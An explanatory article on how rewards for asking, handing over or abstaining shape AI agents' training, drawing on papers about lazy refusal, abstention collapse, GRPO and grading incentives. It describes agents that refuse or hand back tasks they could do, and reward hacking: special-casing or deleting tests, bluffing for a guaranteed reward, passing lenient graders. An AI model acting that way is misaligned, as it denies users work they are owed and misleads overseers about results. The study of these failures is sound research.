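# When AI agents ask for help to avoid hard tasks: rewards that make a question safer than an attempt

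## Asking, handing over, and the credit each earns

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a file editor, a terminal or a web browser. Sometimes an agent should stop and turn to a person because the instructions have a gap or the task is beyond it. Developers train agents to do this by giving credit for it, much as an examiner might give a few marks for leaving an answer blank instead of guessing.

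If an agent earns more credit by handing a task back than it can expect from trying, training will push it to hand back tasks it could have done. A person then takes on the work and often the blame. But if stopping earns no credit, training pushes the agent to guess, cheat, or carry on when it should have stopped.

### Agents, episodes and rewards

Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs input from a person. A coding agent, for example, reads a bug report, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the output and edits again.

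An episode is one run through a task, from the first instruction to the point where the agent stops for good. A grader then gives the episode a number, called the reward. The grader may be a person or another model, but for coding it is often a program that gives 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next step, given everything that has happened in the episode so far. In a language model, the rule assigns a probability to each possible next step. For example, after a failed test, an agent might have a 90% chance of editing the code again and a 10% chance of writing to the user.

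Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The developer runs the agent through many episodes, compares the rewards, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the steps in high-scoring episodes become more likely. The agent can learn to avoid hard work if avoidance scores better than the alternatives, even if it has no dislike of hard work.

### Three acts that people call "asking"

A coding agent might face a test that crashes a parser, the part of a program that reads input, by feeding it a malformed line. The agent can try to repair the parser, or it can cheat, for instance by deleting the test or by making the program recognise the test and return the expected answer. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, includes a rule sheet that prohibits both kinds of cheating and defines reward hacking as any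 approach that produces a passing score without a correct, general solution.

The agent can also turn to a person, and it can do so in several ways that have little in common.

The agent may ask a clarifying question, such as "When the parser cannot read a line, should it return an empty value or an error?" The user replies, and the agent continues the work using the reply. It may instead escalate, which means passing the problem to someone with authority or knowledge that it lacks. For example, if the test contradicts the written specification, the agent can report the conflict to the maintainer who decides which is right, and its part ends there. Or it may abstain, which means declining to answer or act, such as by saying "I could not fix this."

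Escalation and abstention are both handovers, in which the agent stops working on the task and leaves the rest to a person. In an attempt, the agent completes the task and the grader marks the result, whether or not the agent asked clarifying questions along the way.

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for teams of people and agents, already separates these acts, with one type of message for questions during a task and another for abstentions. In one of its examples, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one. The support agent sends a short question with fixed options and a default in case nobody answers in time, then completes the request. In another example, an agent with low confidence and conflicting evidence declares an abstention with a stated category, such as insufficient evidence, and a coordinating program opens an escalation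 to a suitable person. A single stop can therefore be both an abstention and an escalation.

The important difference for training is whether the agent still produces a result to grade. An agent that asks a clarifying question does, and a pointless question won't help it produce a good one. An agent that hands the task over produces no result, so the developer has to decide how much credit to give the handover itself.

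### Questions that obtain a fact and questions that return the job

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested agents on tasks that depend on facts only a person holds. They took coding and database tasks that models could already solve and added three to five blockers to each. A blocker is missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that must be resolved before anyone can complete the task correctly. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without defining how short a quick stop is. One coding task, similar to the case above, omits the value a parser should fall back on when it fails. The designers rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by searching or by a lucky guess.

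In these tests, a language model plays a colleague who answers the agent's questions. It gives the missing information only when a question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues call the skill they measure selective escalation, but these are clarifying questions in the sense used above, because the agent keeps the task after asking.

The question about the parser's return value would pass such a check, but "The test is still failing, how would you like to proceed?" would not, because the user has no missing fact that would answer it. To reply usefully, the user would have to do the agent's task: open the code, find the fault and decide on a repair. Over-asking is a milder fault, in which the agent asks for something that is already in the files or that would not improve the result.

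Wording alone does not always distinguish these cases. "Should I patch the parser or rewrite it?" may be a choice for the code's owner, or it may hand over an engineering decision that the agent could have made itself. Anthropic distinguishes gaps the agent can fill through its own research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. It describes teaching a model to tell them apart as part of one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development.

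### Safe credit and the escape hatch

Safe credit, written *a*, is the guaranteed reward an agent gets for handing over a task or abstaining. An attempt's success probability, written *p*, depends on the agent and the task. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, an attempt earns *p* on average, so handing over scores better whenever *a* is larger than *p*.

Suppose the developer sets *a* at 0.5 and the coding agent has a 40% chance of fixing the parser. Handing over earns 0.5 and trying earns 0.4 on average, so training will favour the handover. Whether that is a good outcome depends on downsides that the reward doesn't include.

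Suppose the engineer who receives the task would need 60 minutes to do it herself. Reviewing the agent's attempt takes her 5 minutes, and if the attempt has failed, which happens six times in ten, she then spends the 60 minutes as well. With an attempt, she therefore spends 41 minutes on average, 19 fewer than if the agent hands the task over without trying, but the reward has steered the agent away from attempting it.

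Suppose instead that a failed attempt corrupts customer records before anyone can review it, and the repair takes two working days. The average time spent on an attempt, including any repair, rises to more than ten hours. The handover is now clearly right, although *a*, *p* and the reward are unchanged.

An escape hatch is a handover that an agent makes because it scores better than a likely failure, when the agent should have tried the task. The agent should have tried if, given the odds when it stopped, an attempt was better overall than a handover. That judgment counts the burdens and harms to everyone, including the person who receives the work, the user who waits for it and anyone a wrong result would harm. A handover is not an escape hatch just because an attempt would have worked by luck.

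Some designs build a comparison of this kind into the agent. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model keeps a running estimate of its own chance of success and passes the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is higher than that of keeping it. The paper ties the method's performance to how well calibrated the small model is. If it is well calibrated, it succeeds on about 40% of the tasks it rates at 40%. But even a perfectly calibrated agent will hand over too much if the developer counts the recipient's time as free.

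### Why developers pay for asking at all

A developer could give no reward for handovers, so that an agent gains nothing by using them to avoid hard tasks. The best-known argument against doing so concerns exams. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) considered graders that give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Some possible answer always has a chance of being right, so guessing it has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores exactly zero. Guessing therefore beats abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday, for example, has an expected score of about 1/365. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails.

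The paper then reviewed ten widely used benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, a coding test that grades a patch only on whether it passes the project's tests. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit but could still score an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer containing made-up claims. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for requests for clarification.

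OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranking the models by accuracy distorts the comparison, because o4-mini comes first despite making almost three times as many errors.

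The proof concerns scores and does not by itself show that models learn to guess. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause false answers. They influence models through developers, who choose training data, methods and finished models by their scores. The formal argument also covers a single question with a single response, and it leaves out cases where the right answer depends on something the user has not said. Agents meet such cases all the time, but the incentive there looks much the same. Trinh and colleagues point out that on an ordinary coding benchmark, an agent that makes a lucky guess about a missing requirement scores as well as one that asked.

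Kalai and colleagues propose giving partial credit for abstaining or deducting points for errors, and stating the rule in the question. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), expresses the rule as credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75% of the marks, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The researchers tested such rules on four leading models of late 2025, with 4,326 questions each. When an error lost three or nine times the points a correct answer earned, all four models in their ordinary form scored below zero, worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question.

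The authors reasonably read this as a sign of overconfidence. But it should also worry the growing number of researchers who now use the scoring rule as a training reward. When a model is overconfident and errors are heavily penalized, it can easily improve its score by answering nothing.

Developers also have a more practical reason to reward questions. Agents tend to fill gaps with assumptions unless they are encouraged to ask. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three tries when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for the missing parts. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. Anthropic reports that it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over assuming. It also warns that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Trinh and colleagues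 similarly object that an agent that asks fifty questions per task would be slower than doing the work by hand.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Training may not find the policy that scores best under a given reward, even when mathematics can identify that policy. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study a rule under which an ideal agent would answer exactly when its chances are good enough. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained step by step on that rule can drift towards refusing everything.

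Training experiments test such claims directly. The researcher changes the reward, retrains the model and compares its behaviour, which gives the strongest evidence that a reward causes a habit. Their weakness is their small scale, so commercial agents may respond differently. Che and colleagues used models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with only one run at the larger size, and Trinh and colleagues trained a model of 32 billion.

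Benchmarks with planted blockers test models after training. Because the designers know where the gaps are, they can count both the questions an agent should have asked but didn't and the ones it asked unnecessarily. These counts don't show which part of the training produced the behaviour.

Other experiments leave the model unchanged and either change its instructions or give it a way to report problems. Their results can depend heavily on the task. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers told GPT-5 to stop and report when a coding test conflicted with its instructions. Cheating fell from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks in full code repositories.

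In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns from real use. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13%, and missing passwords or access for 12%. The user has to supply a missing password, but a choice between approaches could be a useful consultation or a decision the agent should have made itself. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Claude classified the reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations. Even with a full transcript, it would be hard to tell whether the agent was avoiding a hard task, since the transcript wouldn't show what would have happened if the agent had tried.

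## Theory: when handing over pays better than trying

An agent's success probabilities determine whether a reward gives a higher average score for attempting a task or for handing it over. The simplest theory assumes that the agent knows its chances and always does what scores best on average. Trained models depart from both assumptions, sometimes substantially.

### The threshold

If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and a handover earns the safe credit *a*, an attempt has a higher expected score than a handover only when its probability of success is above *a*.

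Many developers also deduct points for failure. If a failed attempt loses *L*, an attempt earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. It beats a handover when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *a*, which rearranges to *p* > (*a* + *L*) / (1 + *L*).

With *a* at 0.4 and no penalty, the threshold is 0.4. A penalty of 1 raises it to 0.7.

When *a* is 0, the threshold becomes *L* / (1 + *L*). Che and colleagues call this Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in terms of penalties. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one and *c* for declining, the system should name a label only when the probability that it is right exceeds 1 − *c*. A penalty of 0.6 for declining corresponds to a safe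 credit of 0.4.

Some researchers choose the threshold τ first and derive the rewards from it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns 0. If the model has probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward for answering is therefore *p* − τ. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

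These versions are equivalent because adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses this fact to treat a penalty for errors as a sure payment for abstaining. If success earns 1, failure loses 1 and a handover earns 0, then adding 1 to each reward and halving the result gives 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for a handover. The agent therefore faces the same choice as one that gets half marks for handing over.

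A ternary reward assigns separate values to a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where these values are 1, −1 and 0. If a model has probability *p* of being correct, its expected reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, so it should abstain whenever *p* is below one half, however hard or easy the training questions are. A developer who gives no reward for handing over can therefore still make it the better option when the model is likely to be wrong, just by penalizing wrong answers.

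### A reward that selects the worst policy

Suppose a coding agent receives ten tasks. Its success probability is 0.9 on five and 0.3 on three, and the other two are impossible, perhaps because their tests contradict the specification. The developer gives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.4 for a handover.

An agent that attempts everything earns 5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0 = 5.4 on average. If it hands over the two impossible tasks, it earns 0.4 for each, which raises the total to 6.2. If it also hands over the three tasks with a 0.3 chance of success, it earns 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.4 = 6.5, so training will favour this policy.

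Now suppose the reward differs from what these outcomes are worth to the people who use the agent. For them, a success is worth 1, a failure is worth −0.2 because someone has to review it, and a handover is worth 0 because all the work remains. An attempt with a 0.9 chance of success is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.88. With a 0.3 chance, it is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16, and an attempt at an impossible task is worth −0.2.

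| Policy | Average reward, *a* = 0.4 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt all ten | 5.4 | 4.48 |
| Hand over the two impossible tasks | 6.2 | 4.88 |
| Hand over those two and the three at 0.3 | 6.5 | 4.40 |

The policy that earns the most reward is the worst of the three for users, even worse than never stopping. Each time the agent hands over a task at 0.3, it gains 0.1 in reward and the users lose 0.16.

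With these true values, the correct threshold is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.17. The developer does not need to match it exactly. Any safe credit above 0 and below 0.3 gives the middle policy the highest reward, because none of the ten tasks has a success probability in that range. A real set of tasks would have some there, and the agent would make the wrong choice on any that fell between the credit and the correct threshold.

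A three-way reward of 1, −1 and 0 leads to the same mistake, even though it gives no safe credit. Under this reward, the policies in the table would earn 0.8, 2.8 and 4.0, in the order listed.

The result depends on failure doing little harm. Once the harm from a failure exceeds about 0.43, attempting the three tasks with a 0.3 chance of success does more harm than good, and a safe credit of 0.4 leads to the right policy. A clear handover may also be useful in itself, for example by saving the next person an hour of diagnosis. If that benefit is worth more than 0.16, the agent should hand those three tasks over. Judging whether 0.4 is too generous requires estimates of both the harm from failure and the value of a handover.

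### When the agent cannot tell its tasks apart

The agent in the example knows which tasks have a 0.9 chance of success and which have a 0.3 chance. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to act on its chance of success but does not ensure that the model knows that chance.

Telling a model the threshold does not solve this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not at the points the thresholds called for. With a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, abstained on 47% of the items, which would be correct only if its chance of being right was below 10% on each of those items. Other work the paper reviews found that an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty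 did.

An agent that cannot tell its tasks apart has to treat them all alike. Its average success probability across the ten tasks is 0.54, so with a safe credit of 0.4 it attempts everything, and with 0.6 it hands over everything, including the five tasks it would nearly always complete. Researchers have seen trained models end up abstaining on nearly everything, which is known as abstention collapse.

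Bottman and Oblomkov found something close to this all-or-nothing pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a fixed number of points. Before training, the model got 70.1% of its answers right, so answering and abstaining would earn the same reward on average at a penalty of 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.34. With a quarter of that penalty, the trained model abstained on 1% of the test problems in one run and 3% in another.

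At four times the break-even penalty, where answering is worthwhile only if the model has at least a 90% chance of being right, the model in both runs ended up abstaining on at least 99% of the problems. These included every problem that the original model had solved in all eight trial attempts. At the low penalties, the model kept answering most of the problems where its success rate was below the threshold. Its average success rate across all the problems was therefore a much better predictor of whether it would answer than its success rate on the individual problem.

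### How an exit discourages effort

An agent can often raise its success probability by working harder. It can read more of the code, write a test that isolates the fault, or check a patch before submitting it. Suppose this extra work raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.6, and the developer deducts 0.25 points for the computing time it uses.

If the agent can't hand the task over, a careful attempt earns 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 and a quick one earns 0.3, so the careful attempt is better. If handing over earns 0.4, it beats both, and the agent makes no attempt. The option to hand over raises the reward that a careful attempt has to beat from 0.3 to 0.4.

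By the users' values in the ten-task example, the careful attempt is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.27, where the 0.25 accounts for the extra work. The quick attempt is worth 0.16 and the handover 0, so the credit has led the agent away from its best option. The loss would also be hard to notice, because a developer who measured the success rate on quick attempts would find 0.3 and might mistake the handovers for good judgement.

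A language model does not get tired, so effort has to affect its behavior in some other way. The reward may penalize effort explicitly, as the deduction for computing time does. A long piece of work is also harder to get right than a short refusal, even when the reward makes no deduction for length.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the second explanation for what they call "lazy refusal". They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require several linked searches of Wikipedia. The model answered 49% of the test questions correctly when it got no credit for refusing, but with a credit of just 0.05 it refused 99.9% of them and got none right.

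A credit of 0.05 should deter an agent only from questions where its chance of success is below 5%, and the run without the credit shows that the model could learn to do far better than that. So the success rate it could have reached cannot explain the refusals. The model probably stopped trying before it had learned to search.

### How an exit prevents practice

With a safe credit of 0.4, handing over a task with a 0.1 chance of success earns four times as much as trying it. But the agent may be able to learn the task. Suppose 200 attempts would raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.7. Over 1,000 such tasks, an agent that always tries earns about 20 on the first 200 and 560 on the other 800, for a total of 580. An agent that always hands over earns 400.

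Training can still favour the handover, because each episode is scored only on its own reward. Early failures therefore get no credit for the later gain they make possible.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, shows how this happens. The model responds to the same prompt several times, and the algorithm makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group has four handovers that score 0.4 each and four attempts that each have a 0.1 chance of success. The expected average score is 0.25. The handovers are 0.15 above it and the attempts are, on average, 0.15 below, so the next update makes handing over more likely.

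The agent then attempts the task less often, so it has fewer successes to learn from. If it attempts the task every time, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one success, compared with only 8% if it attempts the task one time in ten.

The size of the credit may hardly matter at this stage. In its standard form, GRPO also divides the differences from the average by the spread of scores in the group. When every attempt in a group fails, the only scores are 0 and the safe credit, so after the division handovers get the same push whether the credit is 0.05 or 0.4. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) notes this cancellation and turns off the division so that the credit's size matters. The cancellation probably contributed to the result with the 0.05 credit, since Zhang and colleagues used GRPO with this kind of scaling.

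In another version, the model first learned to search from 5,000 worked examples produced by a stronger model. With a credit of 0.2, it then refused 24% of the questions and still answered 49% correctly. The model that started without the examples answered none correctly at the same credit.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the role of practice more directly, using logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model could say that the goal followed and get a guaranteed reward of 0.6 without giving a valid proof, even when the claim was false. Or it could say that the goal did not follow and list everything that did, for a reward of 0.737 if a program accepted the list. The guaranteed option is a bluff rather than a handover, but the model faces the same choice between a guaranteed reward and a risky attempt.

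The starting model's lists were correct 77% of the time, so an attempt earned an average reward of 0.57, slightly less than the bluff. In all four training runs, attempts became rarer at first, but the remaining ones improved until 86% or 87% were correct and their average reward rose to about 0.64. By the end, the model gave the honest answer on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where the goal did not follow.

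In four control runs, the program rewarded attempts at random, with the same 77% chance whether the list was right or wrong. The average reward at the start was identical, but getting better at the task did not increase it. Honest answers fell to 1% or less in all four runs.

On a harder set of puzzles, the model ended with a higher share of honest answers when it first practiced without the guaranteed reward. In three runs where that reward was available from the start, the share fell to between 4% and 15%, then rose to between 20% and 47% by the end. In three other runs, the researchers trained the same starting model by first rewarding only correct proofs and lists, then switching to the original rewards. Those runs ended with between 78% and 82% honest answers.

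Practice kept the agent attempting tasks only when attempts already earned nearly as much reward as the sure option. On the easier puzzles, every run in which an attempt initially earned 80% or less of the sure reward ended with no honest answers. The maths runs followed the same pattern. With a penalty that required 75% accuracy, the model started at 70%, passed 75% within 40 training steps and went on answering 94% of the problems. With a penalty that required 90%, it reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering. A task with a 0.1 chance of success and a safe credit of 0.4 is much further from the threshold than any run that recovered.

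### Stopping partway through

So far the agent has chosen once, at the start. But an agent learns how a task is going as it works, and it may hand over a task after ten minutes even though the task was worth starting.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. It may also stop after any token (a word or part of a word) and receive a guaranteed reward, which is the same whenever it stops. This reward represents the value of falling back on something else, such as a human expert or a stronger model.

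At each token, their rule compares the fixed reward with the expected value of continuing. Continuing earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the text so far. The model stops when this probability falls below the fixed reward. With a fixed reward of 0.4, a model that begins with a 0.7 chance of being correct continues. If a doubtful step lowers that chance to 0.5, the model still continues. If another lowers it to 0.35, the model stops, however much it has already written.

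The researchers prove that, with an exact estimate of the probability, this rule never earns less on average than finishing every answer. It earns more if there is any chance that the probability will drop below the reward along the way. The rule also does at least as well as making the comparison once, before the model begins. It does at least as well as making a single comparison later on if answers that look unpromising cannot recover before that comparison.

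That condition may often fail for agents that can investigate a problem. For example, an agent might have a 0.3 chance of success on a coding task and be able to run one test that reveals how deep the fault lies. One time in three, the fault is shallow and the chance of success rises to 0.9. Otherwise, the task is hopeless. With a safe credit of 0.4, an agent following the rule stops before the test, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. An agent that runs the test before deciding earns 0.9 a third of the time and 0.4 the rest of the time, or about 0.57 on average.

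Davidov and colleagues call this kind of gain the "option value of waiting". If the reward deducts nothing for the test, running it first never scores worse than handing over at once, because the agent can still collect the credit afterwards. If the reward deducts more than about 0.17, an immediate handover scores best again. So a safe credit is most likely to stop an agent from investigating when the reward also penalizes the investigation.

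The researchers fitted a small network, called a probe, to estimate from a model's internal activations the chance that its final answer would be correct. A program ended the response when the estimate fell below a cut-off. The researchers did not train any model to stop, so the experiments test the stopping rule but not whether a model trained on the same rewards would learn it.

They tried the method on two small models. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level problems, Phi-3-mini got 16% right when it finished every answer. When the method stopped 90% of the responses early, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point, either at the start or partway. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best fixed-point method. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, where both models began at 87% or 88%, stopping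 10% of the responses raised accuracy on the rest to 92%, and stopping 90% raised it to 99%.

These percentages count only the answers the models finished. Out of 100 OlympiadBench problems, the Qwen model would have solved about 43 without the rule. The rule stopped it on 90 of them and it solved about nine of the other ten, so the rule prevented roughly 34 correct answers. Handing over that many problems makes sense if the fallback is excellent and cheap, but not if it is an engineer with little time to spare.

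When the method stopped 60% to 80% of the GSM8K responses, it did so after 16 to 34 tokens on average, about a sentence or two. Even when it stopped only a tenth of them, the average stop came before the halfway point. Deciding before the first token saves the most computation. The method kept 63% to 86% of that saving when it stopped a tenth of the responses, and 92% to 95% when it stopped nine tenths.

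Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed reward is unrealistic, because a problem the model has nearly solved is worth continuing even at moderate confidence. For an agent that changes files or databases, the value of a handover can also rise or fall during the work. A clear diagnosis may make the task easier for the next person, while a half-finished database migration may leave it harder than it was at the start.

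### When the credit is too small

If handing over gets no credit and a failed attempt gets no penalty, the threshold is zero, so an attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected score than handing over. Kalai and colleagues describe this incentive to guess in exams.

Guessing did little harm in the ten-task example, where two hopeless attempts together lost 0.4. Suppose instead that each failure carries a penalty of 5, because the agent is working directly on customer records. The five tasks with a 0.9 chance of success are still worth attempting, with an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 each. But the expected reward for attempting a task with a 0.3 chance is now −3.2, and for an impossible task it is −5.

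An agent that attempts everything is then worth −17.6. A safe credit of 0.1, which led to the best policy when failures did little harm, now leads to one worth −7.6. With a credit of 0.4, the agent hands over all five doubtful tasks, for a total of 2.0.

Grading errors lower the threshold further, because training responds to the chance of being rewarded, which may be higher than the chance of being right. If the grader accepts a fraction *q* of failed work, an attempt receives an average reward of *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, and the threshold falls from *a* to (*a* − *q*) / (1 − *q*). With a credit of 0.4 and a grader that passes a quarter of all failures, the agent will attempt any task on which its chance of success is above 0.2.

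*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* shows the effect in one comparison, though with only one or two runs for each condition. Models learned to answer short factual questions and received a credit of 0.85 for "I don't know". The model trained with an answer key as the grader refused 38% of the test questions and got 16% wrong, while the model trained with a more lenient language model as the grader refused 17% and got 33% wrong.

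Cheating shifts the comparison in the same way. Suppose a coding agent cannot fix the parser but can make the program recognise the test, and the trick gets past the grader half the time. The trick earns 0.5 on average, more than the 0.4 for an honest handover. Raising the credit to 0.6 would make the honest handover earn more than the trick, but also more than any honest attempt with less than a 60% chance of success.

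## Theory: how training can end in abstaining on everything

A reward can set exactly the right threshold and still produce a model that abstains on everything. The threshold describes the policy with the highest average reward, but reinforcement learning searches for that policy in small steps, each computed from a sample of the model's current behaviour. If the early steps push the model towards abstaining, it stops producing the answers whose rewards could reverse the shift.

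### Learning from a group of eight

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes the training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Older methods train a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward a response should earn. GRPO needs no such network, because it compares each response with the average of its group. The result of that comparison is the response's advantage:

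advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose a model responds eight times to a hard question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It gives six wrong answers and abstains twice. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each abstention gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The next update pushes the model towards abstaining on this question.

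The division cancels the size of the penalty here, just as it can cancel the size of a safe credit. If a wrong answer lost 4.5 points, the two advantages would be the same.

If all eight responses are abstentions, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Eight wrong answers have the same effect. Groups with identical rewards are common even when abstaining earns no special credit. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports no learning signal in 28% to 45% of training batches on maths problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyses another maths run, in which 59% of 16,882 training steps produced groups with identical rewards, and the share grew during training. A model that fails at maths but keeps trying may still succeed eventually, whereas one that answers only one time in a thousand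 gives no answer in 99.2% of groups of eight.

### The pull back to the original model

Many developers also try to keep the model from drifting too far during training. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and deduct points as the new model's probabilities move away from the copy's. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so researchers call the deduction a KL anchor. A multiplier on the divergence, written β, sets the anchor's strength. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04.

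On this reasoning, if the original model answers nearly everything, anchoring the trained model to it should prevent the trained model from abstaining on everything. Che and colleagues prove that the anchor can fail to do this. Some training runs have no anchor at all. He and colleagues remove it by setting β to zero, which they describe as standard practice.

### The answer-or-abstain gate

Che and colleagues analyse a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Most of their examples use λ = 4.5, which puts Chow's threshold at 4.5 / 5.5, or about 0.82. They split the model's behaviour into two steps. It first chooses at a gate whether to answer or abstain, and if it answers, it then produces the content of the answer.

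The model holds a gate score *v*, which can be any number, and a standard S-shaped function turns the score into a probability *s* of answering. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −7 gives about 0.1%. For a single question, training moves the score by an amount proportional to

*s*(1 − *s*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

Here *m* is the average reward for answering, which equals (1 + λ)*q* − λ when the answer is correct with probability *q*. The term β(*v* − *v*₀) is the anchor's pull towards the original score *v*₀.

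The factor in front, *s*(1 − *s*), is the saturation factor. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. It multiplies both terms in the brackets, so the learning signal from the reward and the pull of the anchor shrink together.

For a question with *q* at 0.3, *m* is −2.85. If the original model answers 88% of the time, *v*₀ is about 2. With β at 0.001 and the score down to −7, the anchor's term in the brackets is only 0.009, and the saturation factor reduces its effect to about 0.000008. The anchor's pull therefore weakens as the model gets close to always abstaining, even though the score is moving further from *v*₀.

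The total deduction for never answering is also small. If the original model answers 88% of the time, it is β × ln(1 / 0.12), or about 0.002 points at this strength. Using a model they fitted to public benchmark scores, Che and colleagues calculate that never answering scores higher than the original behaviour unless β exceeds about 0.12. They put typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05.

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. If the two models are swapped, the deduction grows without limit as answers disappear. Che and colleagues call the swapped version "reverse KL", but *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) uses that name for the ordinary anchor, so a developer needs to check the formula as well as the label.

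### Three conditions for collapse

Training slows as both forces fade, but this alone does not make the model abstain on questions it can answer. On a question with *q* at 0.9, *m* is +0.45, and the reward pushes the gate open. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse happens only when three conditions hold together.

**Answering everything loses points on average.** Suppose 80% of the training questions have a 0.25 chance of a correct answer and 20% have a 0.95 chance. With a penalty of 4.5, answering a hard question scores −3.125 on average and answering an easy one scores 0.725. The average over all questions is −2.36. This average is negative exactly when the average success probability is below the threshold.

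Che and colleagues argue that it is common in practice. Their evidence is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one. Only three models scored above zero at its launch, out of more than 36 by Che and colleagues' count. That figure is out of date, since the test's operator, Artificial Analysis, covered 86 models in a revised version of October 2026. A developer can also train on an easier mix of questions than a benchmark uses.

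The questions share a few gate parameters. Che and colleagues model the gate score as a weighted feature of the question plus an offset common to all questions. The feature ranges only from 0 to 1. Training on the many hard questions lowers the offset, which lowers the gate score for the easy questions too. If each question had its own free parameter, the gate would close on the hard questions and open on the easy ones, as intended.

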